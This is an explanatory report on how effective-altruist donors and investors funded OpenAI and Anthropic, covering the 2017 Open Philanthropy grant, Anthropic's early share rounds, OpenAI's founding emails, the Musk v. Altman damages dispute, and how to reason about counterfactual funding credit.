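# Effective-altruist money in the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and what would have happened without it

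## The funders, the two companies and what a counterfactual claim means

OpenAI and Anthropic are San Francisco companies that build large language models, which are AI programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then hold a conversation or write computer code. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it adopted a capped-profit structure, in which the nonprofit controlled a business that could pay its investors only a limited return, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT. In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In May 2026 it announced that it had raised $65 billion from investors who valued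 the company at $965 billion (Anthropic 2026).

Both companies took early money from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its intellectual source is a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer on what rich people owe to poor people, and two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, began turning the idea into a movement in the late 2000s. The movement focused first on global poverty, but by the mid-2010s part of it was prioritizing the risk that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and some of its richest supporters began to fund work on that risk. They gave OpenAI $30 million starting in 2017, and they supplied much of the first $704 million that Anthropic raised, in 2021 and 2022.

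The claims that effective altruists created the two companies, or that the companies would have been quite different without them, are counterfactual. They compare what happened with what would probably have happened had the money not been given. The size of that difference is the money's counterfactual weight, and the donation figures alone do not measure it.

### Who the funders were

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, give through a foundation called Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, chose the foundation's grants. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient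 Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). So when Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, the money was Moskovitz and Tuna's.

Moskovitz and Tuna are very closely tied to effective altruism. In *Giving in the Light of Reason*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article written around 2018, Tuna answered "Yes" when asked whether she identified as an effective altruist. The article also counts Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, two of Open Philanthropy's leaders, as effective altruists, but it does not include Moskovitz. His money still went to the movement through Open Philanthropy, which had by then become its largest single funder.

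Tuna's account of how the AI grants came about suggests that the donors' staff were partly responsible for them. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety but "didn't fully feel the urgency the way they did", and she relied on the judgement of people she trusted. Karnofsky was the most important of them. He ran Open Philanthropy when it made the OpenAI grant, and he took a seat on OpenAI's board. He is married to Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025.

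Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype. *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the transcript of a conversation with Nathan Labenz at an effective altruism conference, introduces him as a longtime effective altruist. Tallinn did not use the label himself in the conversation, but he named the movement's growth as one of the things that had gone well and referred would-be donors to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity founded by effective altruists. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) states that he believes in effective altruism.

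In 2018 Tallinn said that he supported nonprofits almost exclusively. He argued that an organisation that aimed at both the good of the world and profit would not be great at either, and he was scornful of companies that planned to do fundamental AI research and then turn it into a commercial advantage. In 2021 he led the first investment round of Anthropic, a for-profit AI company. He told Semafor that he invested in AI companies "to displace money that doesn't care", which implies that investors who didn't care would have funded them if he hadn't.

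Sam Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. For some years he was the movement's most famous example of "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job in order to donate the income. In early 2022 FTX's charitable arm opened a Future Fund for long-term causes, including AI risk. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, also invested in Anthropic's second round. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. People have argued ever since about whether he was sincere about doing good, but the answer hardly affects how to classify the money, because he moved in the movement's circles and funded its causes, and its leading figures treated him as one of their own at the time of the investment.

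The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, is the least known of the funders. It took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry in the encyclopedia on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures. An edit history on the EA Forum lists its equity as around $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in assets it could not sell quickly. By July 2022 the figure was about $200 million.

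Macroscopic Ventures' grants show its tie to the movement. It has funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that grew out of the Effective Altruism Foundation, and in May 2021 it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can avoid conflict with one another. Its fields included population ethics and "cause prioritization" (comparing charitable causes by how much good a donation to each would do). In its self-description on Idealist, the group gives its aim as "a future guided by reason and compassion". The phrase is close to the movement's language but is not a declaration of membership.

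It is harder to tell whether two other early investors in Anthropic had ties to effective altruism. One is James McClave, who works at Jane Street, the New York trading firm where Bankman-Fried began his career, and who bought shares in both of the first two rounds. Tolan (2024), in *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group*, traced donations by McClave and his wife, Emily Berger. Most of the money Tolan found went to Democratic politics, including $7.2 million that a nonprofit they run gave in 2022 to a group supporting Joe Biden. But their private foundation also gave about $2.5 million to Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that covers largely the same causes as the movement. The connection to Bankman-Fried through Jane Street and the grant to a sympathetic publication make a link to the movement plausible but do not establish one, so McClave's ties are best treated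 as unknown.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, invested in the first round. A funder should count as linked to effective altruism only if there is positive evidence that they belong to the movement or fund its causes. Investing alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz is not enough, so this report treats Schmidt as an outside investor. If that is wrong, the linked share of the first round was somewhat larger than this classification implies.

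### The money

The record consists of three transactions. The source for the investors in the two share rounds is the EA Forum's *Anthropic* entry, which may not name them all.

| Date | Funders | Recipient | Amount | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, over three years | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | OpenAI | $30 million | Gift |
| 2021 (Series A) | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, McClave, Schmidt, others | Anthropic | $124 million | Shares |
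| 2022 (Series B) | Bankman-Fried (lead), Ellison, Singh, McClave, Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Anthropic | $580 million, of which $500 million from FTX | Shares |

"Series A" and "Series B" are a company's first and second large sales of shares to investors. The amounts in the table are totals for each round, so $704 million is an upper limit on the effective-altruist-linked money in Anthropic. FTX alone accounts for 71% of that sum. Moskovitz is listed as an individual buyer of shares, so his stake in Anthropic differs from Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, although the same fortune is behind both. The mix of investors then changed quickly. In 2023 Anthropic raised another $450 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Spark Capital, and the other investors included Google, Salesforce Ventures and Zoom Ventures.

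The last column of the table matters because it affects who else might have provided the money. A donor gets no claim on future profits, so the people who might have made the same gift to OpenAI in 2017 were other philanthropists. Someone who buys shares can hope to get rich, so anybody with capital and an appetite for risk might have invested in Anthropic in 2021 instead.

### Four questions

"What would have happened without the money?" runs together at least four questions, and they can have different answers for the same payment.

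One counterfactual question is whether the company would have been founded and survived without the money. OpenAI was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy's grant arrived, so the grant could have affected whether OpenAI survived but not whether it was founded. Both parts of the question are open for Anthropic, which raised its first round in the year it was founded.

Timing is less dramatic but probably matters more often. A company that gets its money late may still get it, but will have hired more slowly and trained smaller models in the meantime. The useful measure is runway, which is how long an organisation's cash will last at its present rate of spending. Suppose an imaginary laboratory spends $5 million a month and would need four months to find another backer. If it has five months of cash, it can survive without a $30 million gift because it has time to find the other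 backer, but if it has only three months of cash, it will miss payroll without the gift.

Funders can also influence a company's legal form, either by insisting on a particular structure or by being willing to accept terms that other investors would refuse. They may have no influence if the founders have already decided. OpenAI went from a plain nonprofit to a capped-profit company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company but can elect some of its directors.

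Conduct covers what the company went on to do, such as what it researched, when it released its models and how much it spent on safety. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence conduct, and Good Ventures expected the main benefit of the OpenAI grant to come from a partnership on safety and governance rather than from the cash. An investor's influence on conduct can also fade while its shares keep their value. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn said that as Anthropic and its board had grown, each stakeholder had come to have "less and less voice".

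Claims about how funding affected a company's conduct are also the easiest to get wrong, because funders tend to pick people who already agree with them. According to Semafor, Dario Amodei believes in effective altruism, as Tallinn does. Daniela Amodei told Wired "I don't identify with that terminology", and *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a critical post on the EA Forum, discussed her remark. Whether or not the founders are effective altruists, if they cared about safety before anyone funded them, their later caution is weak evidence of the funding's effect, because they might have behaved the same way with money from a bank.

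The four answers don't settle whether the money did good. Two people could agree on every counterfactual and still disagree about that if one thinks a safety-minded laboratory makes AI less dangerous and the other thinks it adds another competitor to a race.

### Why a share of the money is not a share of the credit

A funder's contribution share, which is their money divided by the total funding, is often a misleading measure of their importance, although it is the most natural one and easy to compute.

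Suppose three donors give a project $40 million, $30 million and $60 million, and the project needs $100 million to go ahead. The $30 million donor has given 23% of the $130 million total. But the other two donations add up to $100 million, so the project would go ahead without that donor, whose money therefore has no counterfactual effect on whether the project exists.

Now suppose that the project needs $110 million. It would have $100 million without the $30 million donor, $90 million without the $40 million donor, and $70 million without the $60 million donor, so losing any one of them would stop it. All three can truthfully claim to have been indispensable, and if each takes credit for the whole project, they have claimed it three times over. The gifts and the 23% figure are the same in both versions of the story.

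If the project needs only $90 million, it can lose either the $40 million donor or the $30 million donor and carry on, but if it loses both, it has $60 million and stops. The project needs one of the two donors, but it doesn't matter which. This case is relevant to effective altruism because "without Tallinn" and "without any effective-altruist-linked money" are different counterfactuals. The second removes several funders at once, and we can't work out its effect by considering each funder separately.

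An early funder's contribution share also shrinks as later investors add money. Anthropic's first two rounds raised $704 million in total, about 1% of the $65 billion it raised in May 2026. But the later investment did not reduce whatever the early money made possible in 2021.

So far the example assumes that when a donor leaves, nobody steps in. Usually somebody might. Replacement funding is the money that others would have supplied had a given funder stayed out, and it fits into the arithmetic easily. Write *G* for the total given, *N* for the amount the project needs, *g* for one donor's gift and *R* for the replacement that would turn up in that donor's absence. The project fails without the donor when

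*G* − *g* + *R* < *N*.

Equivalently, a donor is indispensable when *g* − *R*, the gift minus its replacement, is larger than *G* − *N*, the project's surplus. In the version where the project needs $110 million, the surplus is $20 million. If $10 million of replacement money is available, the $30 million donor is no longer indispensable, but the other two still are. With $20 million available, the $40 million donor is no longer indispensable either. With $40 million, no donor is indispensable, including the one who gave nearly half the money.

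*R* is the hardest of these to estimate. *G* and *g* are in the accounts, and one can make a fair guess at *N* from a budget, but replacement funding is money that nobody paid. One of Open Philanthropy's three tests for choosing causes is neglectedness, which Coefficient Giving (2025) defines as the amount of philanthropic money that a cause already attracts. This is relevant to *R* but doesn't determine it, because an organisation in a badly neglected field may still have wealthy donors who would replace lost funding.

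*R* can also be negative. Investors watch one another, and the lead investor in a share round normally negotiates the price that the others pay. Suppose the $60 million donor gave only because the $30 million donor had already reviewed and approved the project. Without the $30 million donor, the project would lose $90 million and have $40 million left. In the version where it needs $100 million, it could not go ahead without that donor, whose weight had come out at zero.

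Even if other funders would have replaced all of a donor's money, they might have done so later or on different terms. Suppose a venture capital firm would have put in the missing $40 million but wanted votes on the board and a quick product launch. The original donor then made no difference to whether the project existed, but perhaps a large difference to its legal form and conduct. Tallinn's remark about displacing money that doesn't care assumes this kind of replacement. An investor can displace other money only if it would otherwise have come, so on his own theory Anthropic would have found its funding without him, and he invested to change whose money it was. If the theory was wrong and too few others were willing to invest, he helped bring another AI company into existence, which he had not set out to do.

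## How OpenAI was founded and paid for in 2015 and 2016

The founding of OpenAI is unusually well documented because Musk sued his co-founders, which made years of private email public. In the 2024 lawsuit, he argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. Moskovitz's name appears in those emails within a month of the original idea, almost two years before any of his money arrived.

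### Altman's plan

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get startup-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation". Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation.

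By 24 June Altman had a fuller plan. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. A foundation would own whatever they made, and five governors would decide how to use it when it wasn't obvious what would be best for the world. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Moskovitz as governors. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

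This is the earliest documented link between OpenAI and an effective-altruist funder, but it is weak. Altman proposed Moskovitz as a governor but did not mention a donation or say whether he had asked Moskovitz. By November the planned board consisted of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher they were recruiting, and two outsiders were to be added later. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were no longer in the plan.

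In October, Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked whether Musk could give another $30 million over the next five years, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Altman hoped to secure Gates within a week and expected Mark Zuckerberg to decline, since Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Musk wanted to settle governance first because he did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction. The donors Altman was discussing were famous technology billionaires and did not include Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy.

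### The choice of a nonprofit

At trial the two sides disagreed about who had wanted a nonprofit, and each could quote Musk in support. Altman's plan had included one from the first email. On 20 November 2015 he described a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI. Musk objected that it sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and that paying people a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock would muddle their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote. A C corp is an ordinary American business corporation. OpenAI published this email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit form from the start.

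But in another email that November, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a charity under the tax code) and wanted any surplus to go into its cash reserves. He mentioned a great call with Brockman, and Brockman thanked him for a call on 22 November, so Musk probably accepted the idea of a charity about two days after he questioned it. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified that he could have started a for-profit company and "deliberately chose" not to. Both sides were therefore quoting him accurately, but from different days of the same week.

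The founders filed articles of incorporation on 8 December that set up OpenAI exclusively for charitable purposes and not for anyone's private gain. They seem to have believed in this nonprofit structure, but it also helped with recruiting. OpenAI could not match what Google and Facebook paid. Musk admitted this in his draft of the launch announcement and offered researchers the goal and the structure instead. He told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

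Musk's doubts came back within a year. In December 2016 he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because it had less sense of urgency. Those doubts led into the 2017 talks about a for-profit company. But Altman, Musk and their first colleagues had chosen the nonprofit form before any of the movement's funders had given OpenAI money or had a seat from which to influence that choice.

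### A billion dollars in pledges

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). When Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 22 November, Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." On 11 December OpenAI announced commitments of $1 billion from backers including Musk, Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Peter Thiel.

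The billion-dollar pledge was probably useful even though most of it never turned into cash, because it made OpenAI's financial commitment to its staff easier to believe. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make large counteroffers to everybody who had agreed to join. The day after the launch, the founders raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers. They also told the staff that OpenAI was financially committed to them.

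OpenAI actually received much less. It reported about $13 million of revenue and 52 employees on its tax return for 2016. By February of that year it was offering new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 annual bonus, which they could take in stock. Paying all 52 employees on those terms for a full year would have cost $15.6 million. The real payroll must have been lower, since OpenAI hired people during the year and not all of them were researchers. In its first year OpenAI needed millions or tens of millions of dollars, far less than a billion.

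Musk gave more than $15 million in 2016, according to an amended complaint in his lawsuit, which The Hans India quoted. That is more than the nonprofit's revenue for the year. Some of the early money may have passed through YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm, where OpenAI began and from which Brockman's first offer letters went out. Either way, Musk paid for most of the laboratory in its first year.

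Companies also supplied OpenAI with computers on favourable terms. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised it one of the first. That September Altman forwarded draft terms under which Microsoft would provide $60 million of computing for $10 million. The proposed $50 million discount was larger than everything Musk ever gave in cash, so a list of donations understates both what OpenAI had and what it could get from companies with commercial reasons to help.

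Through 2021 the nonprofit received about $133 million in donations. That is 13% of the $1 billion announced, but a third more than the $100 million Altman and Brockman first planned to raise.

### How much Musk gave

Accounts of how much Musk gave OpenAI range from $38 million to $100 million. In March 2023 he posted that he had donated "~$100M", as Fortune (2023) reported. A year later OpenAI put the amount at less than $45 million, with more than $90 million from other donors. In the amended complaint quoted by The Hans India, Musk's lawyers said he had given more than $44 million in cash by September 2020, including nearly $20 million in 2017. They separately listed the office rent and overheads he had covered. At trial Musk testified that he had contributed $38 million "in monetary terms".

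The $100 million figure can be discarded. Musk's lawyers did not repeat it, and it cannot be right if all donors together gave $133 million and donors other than Musk gave more than $90 million of that. It matches the commitment Altman had asked him for in October 2015, so Musk may have been remembering a sum under discussion rather than one he paid. The gap between $38 million and $44 million is harder to explain, and probably depends on which payments each count includes. The gap matters little here, because Musk's share of the donations is 29% on the lower figure and 33% on the higher one.

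Musk became visibly irritated when OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him about paying less than he had promised, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Musk conceded that he had said he would commit up to a billion dollars, and said he gave less because he had lost faith in what OpenAI was doing.

### Would OpenAI have existed without him?

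Musk also told the court that he had contributed his reputation and the company's name, and that "without me it would not exist", according to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), a courtroom update from The Verge.

Altman had once agreed with Musk. In February 2023 he texted him, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", a message that Roytburg (2026) quoted in *Musk vs. Altman* before the trial. In the same message, Altman called him his hero and complained about how much Musk's public attacks hurt, so he may have been generous in order to placate a powerful critic. He was also thanking Musk for all his help, which included much more than donations.

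The emails are evidence that Musk played a large role in recruiting. On the day of the launch he asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", offered to call anyone who was wavering, and said that OpenAI was his top priority. In February 2016 he told Brockman to raise the pay offers and do whatever it took to hire the best people. A researcher deciding whether to turn down Google would have had good reason to care that Musk was involved.

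Musk's cash looks more replaceable, though not easily in the first year, when a new donor would have had to cover most of the budget. Altman's June 2015 plan needed only a small team and a building he already had. He was in touch with other billionaires, and other donors eventually gave more than twice as much as Musk did. Hoffman also covered salaries and operations when Musk withheld money in 2017. So Altman would probably have started some kind of AI laboratory without Musk, but he would have been much less likely to launch it in December 2015 with Sutskever on the staff and headlines about a billion dollars in funding.

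### The Wazzan report

Musk's lawyers hired C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist and venture capitalist, to calculate how much money to ask for. He started with the value of OpenAI's business, which investors had put at $500 billion in autumn 2025. The nonprofit owned a little more than a quarter of the business. Wazzan then attributed 50% to 75% of the nonprofit's value to Musk's gifts and other help, according to PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*.

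A quarter of $500 billion, rounded up, is $130 billion. Half of that is $65 billion and three quarters is about $98 billion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI's attempt to exclude Musk's damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026) gives Wazzan's highest figure for OpenAI as $109.43 billion, which implies that he valued the stake somewhat higher at the top of his range. Including Microsoft's alleged gains, Musk's claim was for $79 billion to $134 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* reported that the defendants' lawyers complained Musk wanted up to 2,900 times what he had put in.

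Everything depends on the 50% to 75%. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed the four factors behind it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026):

- Musk's share of the money given to OpenAI before he left in 2018
- the stake proposed for him in a 2017 table of who would own a planned for-profit company
- the stake he holds in xAI, the AI company he founded later
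- his contributions other than money

In OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft attacked both Wazzan's choice of factors and how he combined them. He gave no weights for the factors. When the lawyers asked him under oath how much of the range came from Musk's donations and how much from his other help, he said that he hadn't "parsed it out". He had not calculated a share for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever or the other donors either. "The other guys would reside in the piece that's left over," he said. He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma but did not know who Kingma was.

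The ownership table is also poor evidence of what Musk's past gifts had achieved, because it was a proposal that depended on future money. It gave Musk 51.2%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. The defendants pointed out that Musk's percentage assumed he would invest $100 million in the new company and become much more involved. He did neither, and the founders never agreed on the split.

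Wazzan also treated early donations as more valuable than later ones, on the grounds that seed money matters more than money given to an established organisation. That is a reasonable general rule, and venture capitalists follow a similar one. But he did not say how much more valuable early donations were, and when the lawyers asked him when OpenAI had become established, he called it "sort of a continuum". Stopping the count in 2018 also leaves out later donors, which increases Musk's share of the money.

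The main problem with the report is that it doesn't estimate what would have happened without Musk. The defendants complained that Wazzan had done no causal analysis. Gonzalez Rogers replied that he didn't have to, since a damages expert may assume that the defendants are liable and work out how much of their gain to attribute to the plaintiff. That may be sound law, but it means that Wazzan never had to estimate how much of Musk's money other donors would have replaced, or ask whether Altman could have found another $15 million in 2016. His percentage is Musk's share of the contributions with several adjustments, and it doesn't measure how much difference Musk made. A cruder version of the method has the same problem. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 23% of the nonprofit's donations through 2021, and 23% of a $130 billion stake is about $30 billion. That figure doesn't show whether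 OpenAI needed the grant.

At a hearing in March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers openly doubted Wazzan's figures. She said a jury would understand that he was "pulling these numbers out of the air", and when Musk's lawyer mentioned the 50% to 75% she interjected "or 2%", according to The Information. She also noted that Musk would have no evidence of damages if she excluded Wazzan's report. She still let Wazzan testify, explaining in her order that the test was whether his method was reliable enough for a court to hear, given how unusual the facts were and how hard startups are to value, not whether she agreed with him.

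No court ruled on the number. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, along with the claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. A separate hearing on remedies, where OpenAI's experts were due to answer Wazzan, stopped when the verdict came in, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), the consulting firm that supplied some of those experts. The outcome is therefore not evidence for or against Musk's claim that OpenAI owed its existence to him.

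### Effective altruists' money and their ideas

Open Philanthropy's grant came too late to affect the founding. An earlier gift from someone else in the movement could have affected it, but there is no sign of one in the founding emails or among the donors named above. This is not conclusive, because American charities do not have to publish their donors' names. Still, it would be odd if nobody had mentioned a large gift from Moskovitz or Tallinn in 2015, especially when Altman was telling Musk which billionaires he hoped to sign up.

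Musk is harder to classify, but it makes more sense to count him as an outside donor who shared one of effective altruism's main worries than as an effective-altruist-linked donor. He gave $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in January 2015, and that November he told Altman that AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". But he made his own decisions about OpenAI, and his emails are mostly about beating DeepMind and hiring people. People who credit or blame effective altruists for OpenAI usually have Open Philanthropy in mind. Under a much broader definition that includes anyone who funded work on AI risk, Musk was an effective-altruist-linked donor, and such money was decisive in OpenAI's first year.

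There is better evidence that the movement's ideas were present at the start than that its money was. According to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, Musk and Altman had both read Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and had both met him by the end of 2015. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, argued in the book that machines much more intelligent than humans might escape human control. Altman's June 2015 plan made safety "a first-class requirement". In November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

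The founders continued to hear arguments from that circle after the launch. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly might be dangerous, and linked to an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with effective altruists. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied the same morning that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." Sutskever may well have already held this view, so the exchange is better evidence that the founders took such arguments seriously than that the essay changed their minds.

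It is hard to say how much these ideas mattered. Altman and Musk also wanted to stop Google from getting to advanced AI first, and they might have started a laboratory for that reason alone. OpenAI's founders would still have read Bostrom's book if Moskovitz and Tuna had never donated. By the time Moskovitz and Tuna's money arrived, OpenAI already had staff, a legal structure and a main donor who typically gave $5 million a quarter.

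## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017

OpenAI started the discussion by asking Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, which is work on preventing AI systems from causing harm. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader deal in which OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years to spend as it wished, and Holden Karnofsky would get a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) published the terms and its reasons that March, after OpenAI's staff had reviewed the text. It did not say how much OpenAI had originally asked for.

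### The terms

The $30 million was general support, so it went into the same account as OpenAI's other money instead of being reserved for particular safety researchers and experiments. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI, so most of the grant probably paid for that. Even a grant restricted to safety research might not have increased total spending on safety. If OpenAI already planned to spend $2 million on safety, a $2 million safety grant would have freed the same amount for other research.

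Karnofsky and another director were to jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit the office about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. He expected to argue for more alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), serious analysis of the policy problems advanced AI might create, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with outside groups that worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

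This was a lot of time for someone who ran a foundation. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy was giving away between $100 million and $200 million a year. The OpenAI grant was therefore 5% to 10% of its annual giving, and it probably took a larger share of Karnofsky's attention.

Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", particularly the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. The fairest test of the grant is therefore whether it changed OpenAI's behaviour. But Open Philanthropy also wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial on its own, which rules out the idea that it was reluctantly funding research it thought harmful in order to gain influence. People who have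 argued about the grant since then tend to quote only one of these statements.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the research, and employed top researchers. By "transformative" it meant AI that could change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It thought that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, and that Vicarious, a more secretive company, might fit it too. OpenAI was the natural choice because it relied on donations, whereas Google owned DeepMind and a charitable gift would not have put Karnofsky on its board.

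Open Philanthropy thought such organisations mattered because safety researchers would increasingly need to work inside them. It also thought that a leading laboratory that took AI risk seriously could make the subject more respectable elsewhere, and that people would listen to the laboratory on policy if transformative AI seemed close. Open Philanthropy expected to learn about the field and meet its best researchers through the partnership.

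Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised by the size of the grant. Part of its explanation was that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he put the probability of transformative AI in that period at 10% or more. If the probability was exactly 10% and the grant was worthless otherwise, its benefit if transformative AI did arrive in that period would have to be worth $300 million for the $30 million grant to break even. That is small compared with the successes Karnofsky was looking for, which were on the scale of the Green Revolution, the mid-20th-century improvement in crops that he credited with saving up to a billion people from starvation.

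Open Philanthropy's other reason was flexibility. It thought that planning more than ten years ahead was very hard, and that a close relationship with a leading laboratory would be useful in many possible futures, whereas a particular line of safety research might turn out to be irrelevant.

At its launch OpenAI had stressed distributing AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the danger from AI or increase it, for example if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had published material in which it was more willing to accept secrecy, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them. It expected new disagreements, and saw their different starting assumptions as a reason to work together.

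In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether $30 million of general support might speed up the development of AI and leave less time to make it safe. This later became the main criticism of the grant. Open Philanthropy may have considered the question privately, since it wrote that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". Karnofsky defended this sort of reticence in the 2018 interview, saying that a funder that makes risky bets relies on relationships and expertise that it can't always put into words. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the reasons for the grant that weren't published.

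### Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The advisers' jobs at OpenAI are more troubling than the shared house. Open Philanthropy said it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of its advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked for OpenAI. It did talk to other AI laboratories and to safety organisations before deciding, and many people unconnected to the household would have put OpenAI near the top of the field. But it did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had recused themselves. It also judged OpenAI's leaders to be "highly value-aligned with us", a judgement that friends and future relatives are badly placed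 to make.

Open Philanthropy expected communication with OpenAI to be easy partly because the two staffs already knew each other and both worked in San Francisco, neither of which depended on the grant. Karnofsky could have discussed alignment with Amodei and Christiano at home without it. The grant gave him a vote on the board, a formal role in overseeing safety, and a reason for the rest of OpenAI's leadership to listen to him.

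### How large the grant was

The $30 million grant was enormous by the standards of AI safety in 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for much longer than OpenAI had existed, yet Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, one sixtieth of the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes another grant to MIRI in October 2017, of $3.75 million over three years. That is $1.25 million a year, an eighth of what OpenAI was getting.

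| Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI | Amount |
|---|---|
| General support, 2016 | $500,000 |
| General support, 2017 (three years) | $3,750,000 |
| General support, 2019 (two years) | $2,652,500 |
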